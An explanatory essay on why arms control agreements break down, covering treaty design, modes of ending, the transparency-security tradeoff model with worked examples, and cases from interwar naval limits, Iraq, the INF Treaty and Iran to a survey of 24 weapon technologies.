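# Why arms control agreements break down: technological change and shifting power

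## What are arms control agreements, and in what ways do they end?

The standard definition of arms control, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin supplied in 1961, is all military cooperation between "potential enemies" that serves to make war less likely, to reduce its scope and violence if it comes, or to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. The best-known examples are the Cold War nuclear treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles, but the practice is about three centuries old and covers far more than missiles.

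The definition is based on an agreement's purpose, so the contents can vary widely. Two rivals may cut their weapons, freeze them at current numbers, keep troops back from a border or promise to warn each other before a missile test. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany, alongside the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) criticizes many analysts for quoting Schelling and Halperin but forgetting how broad the definition is when they look for lessons.

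States also sign for different reasons, and the reasons affect what counts as failure. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three: disarmament, stability and advantage. People who want disarmament tend to treat each treaty as a step towards the next. People who want stability hope to limit certain dangerous weapons permanently, and usually regard any later revision as a mistake. A government seeking advantage wants to restrain its rival more than itself, and may see leaving as good policy once the treaty no longer does that. Most successful agreements have served several of these purposes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and fortified bases to favour defence in the Pacific, and it also held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten allowed to either Britain or the United States.

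Arms control agreements of any kind are rare. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, which is fewer than one a year worldwide and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of world GDP, after eleven straight years of growth. Arms control could save only part of that sum, because some of it pays for wars in progress. Ukraine alone spent an estimated $84.1 billion, 40 per cent of its GDP. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arming is puzzling for the same reason that war is, since two states could in principle negotiate the result that an arms race would bring them and save the money they would have spent on it.

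### The parts of an agreement

Suppose that two rival states, Arden and Belmar, agree to limit their missiles on these terms:

- Each state may have no more than 100 long-range missiles.
- A long-range missile is a ballistic missile (one that a rocket throws upwards and that then falls towards its target), launched from land, with a range above 1,000 kilometres.
- Each missile counts as one from the day it leaves the factory, whatever it carries.
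- Each state may watch the other by satellite, and neither may hide its missiles from view. Each may also inspect the other's missile bases ten times a year.
- The treaty lasts ten years, and the two states may extend it once, by five.
- Either state may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its highest interests.

Real treaties have the same parts in much greater detail. One example is New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear forces ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). It set three ceilings for each country: 700 deployed delivery vehicles (the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads to their targets), 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each country could choose its own mix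 of forces within those ceilings.

What a treaty restricts depends as much on its definitions as on its numerical limits. Under the invented treaty, Arden could build as many missiles as it liked with a range of 950 kilometres, and as many sea-based missiles of any range, without cheating. New START's negotiators put their definitions in a protocol with the same legal force as the main text, and also listed the existing types of missile and bomber by name.

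Counting rules fix how many units a given weapon counts as under a limit, so they affect how many weapons a state can lawfully have. If Arden puts three warheads on each of its 100 missiles, it has 300 warheads and still complies with a limit on missiles. If the two states had limited warheads to 100 instead, 33 such missiles would have nearly filled the quota. Negotiators have chosen different rules at different times. START I, the 1991 treaty on the same forces, assigned each type of missile or bomber an agreed number of warheads, whatever was actually on board. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the later treaty used the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry more. A state that reported 1,550 warheads could therefore lawfully have had more than 1,550 weapons available for those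 missiles and bombers.

A counting rule also has to specify when a weapon starts to count. Under New START, a missile counted once it first left its production plant, a silo once its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launchers once the submarine was launched. The negotiators probably picked these events because an outsider has some chance of seeing them.

A state can monitor another's compliance unilaterally, with its own satellites, spies and sensors, or cooperatively, through inspections and exchanges of data. The treaty term for the satellites and sensors is "national technical means". New START provided for both kinds of monitoring. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or conceal weapons from them, and each could inspect the other's missile, submarine and air bases. But an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn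 things that would help in a war, so more monitoring is not always better.

Many modern treaties also set up a consultative commission, which the invented treaty lacks. This is a standing body of the parties that handles compliance questions and technical changes. Under New START, either party had the right to raise the question in the commission if it believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, but the treaty did not guarantee it any particular answer.

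### How agreements end

Arden and Belmar's treaty could stop working in several ways, and only some of them involve anyone breaking a promise.

An arms control agreement can expire. If two states sign a ten-year treaty and do not extend it, its limit lapses as written. Expiry can accompany success if a newer treaty takes over. When New START entered into force, for example, it replaced a 2002 treaty. Expiry is a breakdown when at least one party still wanted limits but the parties could not agree on a successor, as happened when New START itself ran out on 5 February 2026.

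A state can also withdraw lawfully. The exit clause in New START, like the one in the invented treaty, let the departing state judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to give three months' notice and describe those events, but no court or third party would have reviewed the description. In practice, a government can therefore lawfully leave such a treaty almost whenever it wants to. The statement accompanying the notice is useful but weak evidence of motives, since officials write it to justify a decision they have already taken. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists two American withdrawals, from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019.

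Suspension is less clear-cut, because a government stops carrying out some or all of its duties and says so, yet remains a party. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it promised to respect the numerical limits but ended inspections, data notifications and meetings of the treaty's commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), the US State Department called the step "legally invalid" because New START had no provision for suspension. The United States then withheld its own data, leaving each side to check the other's compliance with the limits only through its own monitoring.

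Belmar might instead keep a 101st missile in a warehouse and say nothing. An undeclared violation does not end a treaty by itself. Arden may never discover it, or may decide that a treaty with one extra missile is better than none. Egel and Vaynman give two Soviet examples. The Soviet Union built a radar that violated the ABM Treaty, and it violated the unratified SALT II agreement on long-range nuclear forces by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Neither agreement collapsed as a result, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate new ones while the disputes were still unresolved.

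Finally, a treaty can survive on paper after it has stopped restraining the parties. Suppose Arden and Belmar both stay at 100 missiles and welcome every inspector, while each builds several hundred missiles for its ships. Nobody has violated the treaty, but its limit no longer restrains anything that either side cares about. A treaty can also survive on paper after a party stops carrying it out. Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 2007 and accepted no inspections between then and its formal withdrawal in 2023. This kind of failure is the hardest to assign a date to, and anyone who counts only formal exits will miss it. The Congressional Research Service also judges that Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to change its planned nuclear forces by much, so some limits that seem to have stopped mattering may never have mattered greatly.

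The main cases ended as follows.

| Agreement | Signed | Subject | Parties | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Battleships and fortified Pacific bases | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Japan gave notice in 1934; the treaty ended in 1936 |
| London Naval Treaty | 1930 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines | United States, Britain, Japan; France and Italy in part | Limits expired in 1936 |
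| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles | United States, Soviet Union | Five-year term ended in 1977; both states agreed to observe the limits until they completed SALT II |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | United States withdrew in 2019 |
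| CFE Treaty | 1990 | Major non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals | 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact at signing | Russia suspended in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; the United States and its NATO allies then suspended |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over one another's territory | 34 states before the first exit | United States withdrew in 2020; Russia announced its own exit in 2021 |
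| New START | 2010 | Long-range nuclear warheads and delivery vehicles | United States, Russia | Russia suspended in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |

In five of the eight cases, a leading party gave notice and left. The departing government did not necessarily cause the breakdown, since it may have been reacting to something its rival did or to a weapon that neither side had foreseen. The eight cases cannot show how often agreements fail, because they are famous cases among great powers, out of some 225 agreements. An agreement that ends badly may also have achieved a good deal first. The parties to the CFE Treaty removed or destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of military equipment, and according to the Congressional Research Service, almost everyone agrees that the treaty met most of its original aims.

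### Breakdown and failure to agree

Three suspected causes recur across these cases. First, the checks that prove a state's compliance may also expose it to attack, so it restricts or refuses them. Second, new weapons may fall outside a treaty's definitions or undermine the forces it was meant to keep in balance. Third, a rising state, whether or not it is a party, may gain power that the agreement does not cover, until the terms no longer suit one of the signatories. These causes compete with more familiar explanations such as cheating, hostility and domestic politics. Vaynman also uses domestic politics to explain why agreements form.

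Any test of these causes has to distinguish the breakdown of an agreement from the much more common case in which rivals never reach one. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why agreements are scarce, and it would take further argument to show that their explanation also accounts for the collapse of a particular agreement. Studying only collapsed treaties makes the monitoring problem look smaller than it is, because most treaties that exist are ones whose monitoring both sides could tolerate when they signed. The problem does the most harm by preventing treaties altogether, as when a state refuses every inspection from the start.

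Monitoring can explain a breakdown only if something changed after the agreement was signed. The weapons may have become smaller and easier to hide, so that the old inspections no longer sufficed, or the bases may have come to hold new secrets. The same is true of technology and power. A weapon that everyone knew about at the signing, or an imbalance that the negotiators had already taken into account, is unlikely to have caused a collapse twenty years later.

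Some cases are hard to classify. The CFE Treaty broke down in part because its parties could not bring a replacement into force. In 1999 they signed a revised version to account for the end of the Warsaw Pact and the growth of NATO. The NATO members declined to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. When Russia suspended the original treaty in 2007, it cited the missing ratifications as one of its grievances.

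## Why can checking compliance make a state less safe?

Inspectors who come to count missiles can also see how well guarded a base is and how ready its crews are, so proving compliance can reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why arms control agreements are scarce. Although a government cannot easily prove how determined it is, it can let its rival inspect its facilities to prove that it is not building missiles. A fuller explanation has to account for why governments so often refuse such inspections.

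### A model of the bargain

Suppose that Arden wants to limit Belmar's arms, and that the two states are also dividing something they both want, worth 1 in each period. In Coe and Vaynman's model, each period runs as follows:

1. Arden either takes a costly action against Belmar, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed goods.
2. Belmar decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
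3. If Belmar accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arming. Investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Everyone sees a success at once.
4. If the investment fails, Arden still learns of the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if Belmar is open to monitoring. Arden never gets a false alarm.

Arden's costly action could be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up. They are equivalent in the model because each is costly and meant to preserve Arden's power relative to Belmar's.

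The numbers in this example are invented. Both states discount the future by a factor *δ* of 0.9 a period, so the whole stream of goods is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Arming costs 0.1 and has a 0.2 chance of success. Before Belmar arms, conflict is worth 5.3 to Arden and 4 to Belmar, so it destroys 0.7 of that total. Once Belmar has armed, conflict is worth 7.5 to it.

Without a deal, Belmar arms, because its expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (7.5 − 4) = 0.63 is well above the cost of 0.1. Arden could tolerate this, but Belmar's repeated attempts would use up about 0.36 on average, leaving 9.64 to divide. Belmar could expect about 4.46 from arming in peace, and Arden will not accept less than the 5.3 it can get by fighting. Together these come to 9.76, more than the 9.64 available, so Arden attacks first. Belmar also keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that it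 does this to avoid weakening itself in the coming conflict, not to hide its arming, which everyone already expects.

A deal would save the 0.7 that conflict destroys, and Arden can use that saving to reward Belmar for complying. A closed deal, which relies on Arden's own satellites and spies, is possible if

*δ* [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *δλ*(*N* − *P*) − *k*

where *S* is the saving, *N* is Belmar's conflict value once armed and *P* is what Belmar gets if the deal collapses. The right side is Belmar's temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward it could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because its arming succeeds and becomes public or because Arden catches a failed attempt. With the numbers above, the condition is 0.63 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) ≥ 0.53, so Arden needs a detection chance of about 0.80. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If Arden's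 own monitoring gives it only 0.5, no closed deal is possible.

Belmar could raise that figure by admitting inspectors, but what they learn would also help Arden in a conflict. Suppose inspections shift conflict value from Belmar to Arden at a rate of 0.2 per unit of added detection, so raising detection from 0.5 to certainty would shift 0.1. Arden then has a better alternative to the deal, which leaves less to reward Belmar with. The transparency requirement becomes 0.63 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*) ≥ 0.53 + 0.18 × 0.2 × (*τ* − 0.5), and the minimum *τ* rises slightly, to about 0.82.

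An open deal must also satisfy a security requirement. Arden must not prefer to attack with the help of what its inspectors have found, and Belmar must not prefer to throw them out and arm. Both can be content only if the values of these two alternatives fit within the total:

1 + *δW* − *k* + *δ*[*λN* + (1 − *λ*)*C*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

Here *W* is Arden's conflict value while its inspectors have access, and *C* = 4 is Belmar's value without a deal. The condition reduces to 5.13 + 0.9*W* ≤ 10, so *W* can be at most about 5.41. Inspections can therefore add at most 0.11 to Arden's original 5.3. At a rate of 0.2, they stay within that limit even if detection is certain. At a rate of 0.5, Belmar is safe only if the chance of detection is no higher than about 0.72, but Arden needs a chance of about 0.87.

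| Conflict value shifted to Arden per unit of added detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | No |

In the severe case, Arden and Belmar cannot reach a deal because Arden cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. This is true even though both states would gain from a deal and Belmar could make cheating as visible as Arden liked. In the extended model in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, where both states can arm and inspect, a severe tradeoff for either one is enough to prevent agreement.

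In the model, if inspections revealed only whether Belmar was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however much Belmar stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, Arden would see any attempt as soon as it began and could respond at least as well as it could have without an agreement. In the meantime, both states would save the cost of the arms race.

The proof depends on the assumption that a state can do very little arming in a single period. In the example, if the value of being armed rises from 7.5 to 8.2, even certain detection no longer supports a deal, because the temptation (0.656) exceeds the largest possible penalty (0.63). Arden always catches the attempt, but one period late, after Belmar has had a one-in-five chance of finishing. The corollary is therefore much more convincing for battleships than for a weapon that a state could complete in one quick breakout.

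The severity of the tradeoff should depend partly on the weapon and partly on the state. Small weapons require more intrusive searches if a state can make them quickly, at many sites, or in forms that resemble civilian goods. Those searches endanger the state more if the sites also hold unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs, with a ban on building bombs from it. A state produces fissile material slowly in a few large plants, but it could build bombs at almost any military base under cover of ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore have to visit bases that hold many other secrets.

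### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and made lifting sanctions conditional on Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. Iraq had destroyed its stocks and suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

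Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to the danger inspections posed to Saddam Hussein himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also had good reason to question the Special Security Organization, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked were to sites of this kind. American officials took the refusals as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

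Unilateral monitoring could not establish whether Iraq was complying. American intelligence had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and inspectors learned of other concealed work only when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection and there would have been no war in 2003.

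That last step is doubtful. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, attributes Iraq's behaviour mainly to a belief that nothing it did would end the sanctions. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the view that disarmament alone should end them. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. On this account, Iraq also wanted to hide evidence of what it had once built until 1995. It admitted whatever it thought the inspectors already knew, and disclosed much more after Kamil defected. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a similar trap, in which further revelations and continued denial both made sanctions relief unlikely, and adds that Iraq's leaders struggled to control their subordinates.

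The events of 2002 also fit Coe and Vaynman's argument poorly. Saddam let inspectors back in that November, and the head of their mission recalled an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. The United States invaded four months later. Whether more openness would have prevented the war depends on why the United States invaded, which historians dispute. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) sorts them into a security school, which holds that the main motive was the threat from weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that it was to extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, perfect inspections would probably not have saved Saddam. The tradeoff explains well why Iraq shut inspectors out of particular buildings in the late 1990s, but it explains the invasion much less well.

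### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The great powers limited their large warships in the 1920s and 1930s, but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman trace the difference to monitoring. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to inspect the number of ships or the size of their guns, because nobody could seriously doubt the facts. A navy might have exceeded its permitted tonnage without anyone noticing, but only by too little to matter much. The Washington and London treaties were therefore closed deals, meaning they contained no cooperative monitoring.

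Armies and aircraft were harder to monitor. Conscription gave a country a reserve of trained men who were not counted in its standing army, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspections could have solved at least part of this problem. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France believed this had worked. But Germany had to accept inspections because it had lost the war, and Britain was free to refuse them.

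Britain refused inspections because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low. The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn how weak the American defences in the Philippines were. France, which feared a German revival, would not accept limits on land or air forces without inspections.

The American worry fits the model exactly, but the British one fits less well. In the model, the danger is that the monitoring state will itself attack or build up its arms. British ministers mainly feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise, made in the Locarno treaty, to defend it against German attack.

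Coe and Vaynman also consider whether governments simply preferred to limit offensive weapons, but they find little support for this in the conference records or in internal British and American discussions. Delegations argued about which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### The bargain over INF inspections

SALT I could do without inspections because satellites could count fixed silos. But the missiles that the INF Treaty banned had mobile launchers, which could move at night. Both governments thought they needed inspectors but were afraid of them.

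According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. The Soviet Union refused because it believed inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet visitors. Officials nicknamed it "Fruit Loops", after the breakfast cereal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the cereal. The CIA suggested no on-site inspections.

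In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators found a narrower way to check. The hardest problem was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages of the two missiles were identical, and opening every canister to tell them apart would have revealed far too much about the SS-25. American engineers proposed an X-ray scanner at the factory exit that would check only the dimensions of the second stage, where the missiles differed. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of one production site in each country and inspections of declared sites, some at short notice. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought it could not hide enough to matter.

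The Soviet reassessment had less to do with equipment than with Mikhail Gorbachev's civilian advisers, who came to think that the generals opposed inspections chiefly to conceal waste and disorder. In 1986 the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected in the Politburo that inspectors would see the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the political members overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspections to stop at the gates, though Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of the Soviet offers were bluffs.

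This is their best case, since the weapons and the two states stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But much else changed too. Vaynman argues in her later book that when domestic change, such as a new leader, creates uncertainty, states that expect deception can be led to take a calculated risk on a heavily monitored agreement. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, so that explanation seems to fit the treaty at least as well.

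### How strong is the evidence?

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. They take this as a sign that the tradeoff could be responsible for a substantial portion of all failures to control arms. The figure shows that the rivalries were enormous, but not that the tradeoff caused 40 per cent of arming, because the rivals would have spent a good deal under almost any agreement and had other reasons for not agreeing. A share of spending is also a poor measure of a share of failures, since two poor neighbours who never managed to limit their tanks count as one failure but add very little to world spending.

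Coe and Vaynman chose cases that vary in period, weapon and type of state, rather than sampling at random. This is a reasonable way to see how widely an idea might apply, but a poor way to estimate how often it does. They study two pairs of Cold War negotiations in detail. Each pair includes a failure and a success, which is better than studying only failures but still leaves out the many rivals who never began to negotiate.

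A harder problem is measuring how severe the tradeoff is without looking at the outcome. If a researcher judges severity by whether talks succeeded, every case will fit the theory. Coe and Vaynman try to avoid this by relying on what officials wrote at the time, and some of that evidence is strong. A 1951 CIA estimate described the conflict between thorough inspection and American secrecy decades before the Soviet Union accepted an agreement with inspections on its own territory. The Soviet Union did accept on-site inspection under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which would not bring inspectors near its important military secrets. This makes it less likely that the Soviets rejected inspections elsewhere on principle.

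The evidence from the INF talks is weaker. The appendix cites a newspaper article from March 1987 for an American proposal it dates to 1980–83, and most of its evidence of American second thoughts comes from 1987 or later. It is therefore unclear how severe American officials thought the tradeoff was during the first round. Public proposals are also unreliable evidence, because the United States sometimes asked for inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse. A better test would first score each weapon on the physical features in the theory, such as the number of sites and the secrets they hold, and then check which weapons states managed to limit.

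The model keeps its numbers fixed, so a deal that suits both sides lasts forever. If one of them changes, a signed agreement could break down. Suppose Arden and Belmar agree on inspections that have a 0.85 chance of detection and help Arden at a rate of 0.2. Arden's conflict value is then 5.37, just under the limit of 5.41. If Arden later buys weapons that make the same information more useful, and the rate rises to 0.5, its conflict value becomes 5.475. This is above the limit, so the deal fails even though neither side has cheated.

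None of Coe and Vaynman's cases is a signed treaty that collapsed in this way. They attribute the end of the interwar naval limits to political change in Germany and Japan. Iraq comes closest, if its acceptance of long-term monitoring in 1993 counts as an agreement. After Kamil's defection, the inspectors began investigating how Iraq concealed things and asked for more access to military sites and palaces. The risk to Saddam therefore rose after he had let them in, which is the kind of change the theory requires. But his hopes of sanctions relief were fading during the same years, which makes the case a weaker test of the theory.

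### Can states avoid the tradeoff?

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors could make inspections unnecessary, as reconnaissance satellites did for some Cold War limits. They conjecture that most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century partly because electronic communications and overhead imagery gave states new ways to monitor one another from outside. But sensors help only with things they can recognise from a distance, and satellites were of little use for monitoring the mobile INF missiles. Another possibility is to design an instrument, like the X-ray scanner, that collects only the information needed to answer one question. The Soviet Union still had to let Americans install the scanner, however, and later complained that its images were several centimetres too large.

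Open societies should also find agreement easier. Where a free press reports on the armed forces and private firms own the relevant factories, rivals can learn a good deal without inspectors, and inspectors have fewer secrets to uncover. But a treaty cannot give a state a free press, and many rivalries include at least one closed state. A particular difficulty arises when one rival is more open than the other. The United States thought its own openness put it at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted because it had more to reveal.

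The most direct remedy is to have a third party inspect the sites and report only whether the state is complying. If both rivals trusted it completely, the tradeoff would disappear. But they may suspect it of covering up violations or leaking secrets. Iraq's experience with UN inspectors shows that the fear of leaks can be justified.

Iran is the current example. Its 2015 nuclear agreement gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but did not provide for monitoring military bases. Coe and Vaynman, writing before the recent wars, defended that gap because access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes further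 strikes on nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that by 19 November Iran had still not let the agency back into the sites bombed in 2025, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). A government would say this whether it feared another attack or had something to hide. Even an inspectorate that both sides trusted to keep secrets could not promise Iran that nobody would bomb the sites again.

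## Which weapons technologies can be limited, and how does that change over time?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that states manage to limit some weapons and not others partly because inspections differ in how much they reveal about the rest of a country's military and industry. Inspectors at a drone factory might learn a good deal about a country's army and its electronics industry, while inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about its tanks or aircraft.

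Almost every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses. Rockets launch satellites, explosives clear rock and reactors generate electricity. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so this overlap alone cannot prevent agreement. Vaynman and Volpe divide the overlap into two properties, distinguishability and integration.

### Distinguishability and integration

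Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The harder this is, the more monitoring a treaty needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, whereas some disease agents with both medical and military uses are microscopic.
- **Development pathway.** The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so civilian and military nuclear programmes look much alike until the last step.
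- **Deployment pattern.** By the 1970s the superpowers kept many missiles in underground silos at isolated sites, but launched spacecraft from large pads above ground.
- **Speed of conversion.** The faster a state can turn civilian equipment into weapons, the less time its rivals have to notice.

Integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology, affects how much monitoring can harm the inspected country. It has two attributes, the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, which matters because cheap technologies tend to spread. An inspector who examines a widely used technology may learn about other weapons that share its parts, or about unrelated equipment at the same base. Visits to civilian factories can reveal trade secrets and show an enemy which buildings to bomb to stop wartime production. Vaynman and Volpe score military and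 civilian integration separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery for many purposes, for example, while civilians use it mainly to set off avalanches.

Together the two properties give four cells:

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects for a limit. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
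| **Many uses** | States monitor from outside or restrict inspections. Example: warships | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: cyber weapons |

Inspectors have to go inside nuclear plants because satellites can find a plant but usually cannot show what happens in it. States have accepted these visits because inspectors learn little there about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they mentioned no danger to West Germany's armed forces. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

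Distinguishability in this sense concerns only the difference between military and civilian technology, so it does not cover the INF negotiators' trouble in telling the SS-20 from the SS-25, which were both military missiles. Vaynman and Volpe classify the INF missiles as easy to distinguish and widely used, and they expect restricted inspections for weapons of that kind. The actual inspections were highly intrusive, but they still count the case in their favour, partly because the treaty ended the inspections after a set period, which limited how much each side could learn.

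### The evidence from 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in the modern era. They compiled their list from earlier studies, histories of failed talks and the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. It contains 24 technologies. Five of these changed rating on at least one of the two properties at some point, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode they wrote a case study, rated both properties as high or low, and examined whether states reached an agreement, how they monitored it and what officials said about monitoring. They count multilateral export controls as agreements, along with limits that victors imposed on defeated states.

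| Cell | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | 16, including 3 imposed on defeated states |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (dead zone) | 5 | 1 |

The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space systems since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to join them. The only agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. They judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and the other five are neutral.

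Distinguishability, or how easily states can tell military from civilian uses, accounts for most of the pattern. States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 episodes where the uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they were not. There is much less evidence on integration, or how many uses a technology has. Among those 11 episodes, states reached agreement in three of the six where the technology had few uses and in one of the five where it had many.

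Even that gap depends on a questionable piece of coding. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology are both scored as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology, which has a treaty with intrusive inspections, among the technologies with few uses, and put biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology were moved into the dead zone, the rates would be two in five outside it and two in six inside it, and the gap would almost vanish. If biotechnology were moved out instead, the rates would be four in seven and none in four, widening the gap. The theory rests more on the case studies than on these rates. Still, when two technologies with the same scores are put in different categories, and each category is the one where that technology's treaty fits the theory, it is reasonable to suspect that the outcome influenced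 the coding.

Vaynman and Volpe also treat some absences of agreement differently from others. They count hypersonic vehicles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, as neutral because other factors made a limit unattractive. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes hypersonic systems as increasingly difficult to monitor. That may be true, but it does not explain the lack of a limit if governments did not want one. But Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support, although their results record no attempt to limit them and armies would probably have kept their lorries even if inspections had been perfect.

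The dataset leaves out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, stealth, communications and manufacturing methods. Vaynman and Volpe excluded these because states had little to gain from limiting them. They say that most would have fallen in the dead zone and had no agreements, so including them would have seemed to support the theory. Leaving them out makes the test harder for the theory, but it also means that we can learn little from the results about limits on components.

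### Missiles from the 1964 freeze to SALT I

Technologies that moved from one category to another are better evidence, because the same two governments negotiated before and after the change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence could already find the main Soviet space facilities, according to a 1962 estimate. But the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the United States asked to inspect both missile and space-launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

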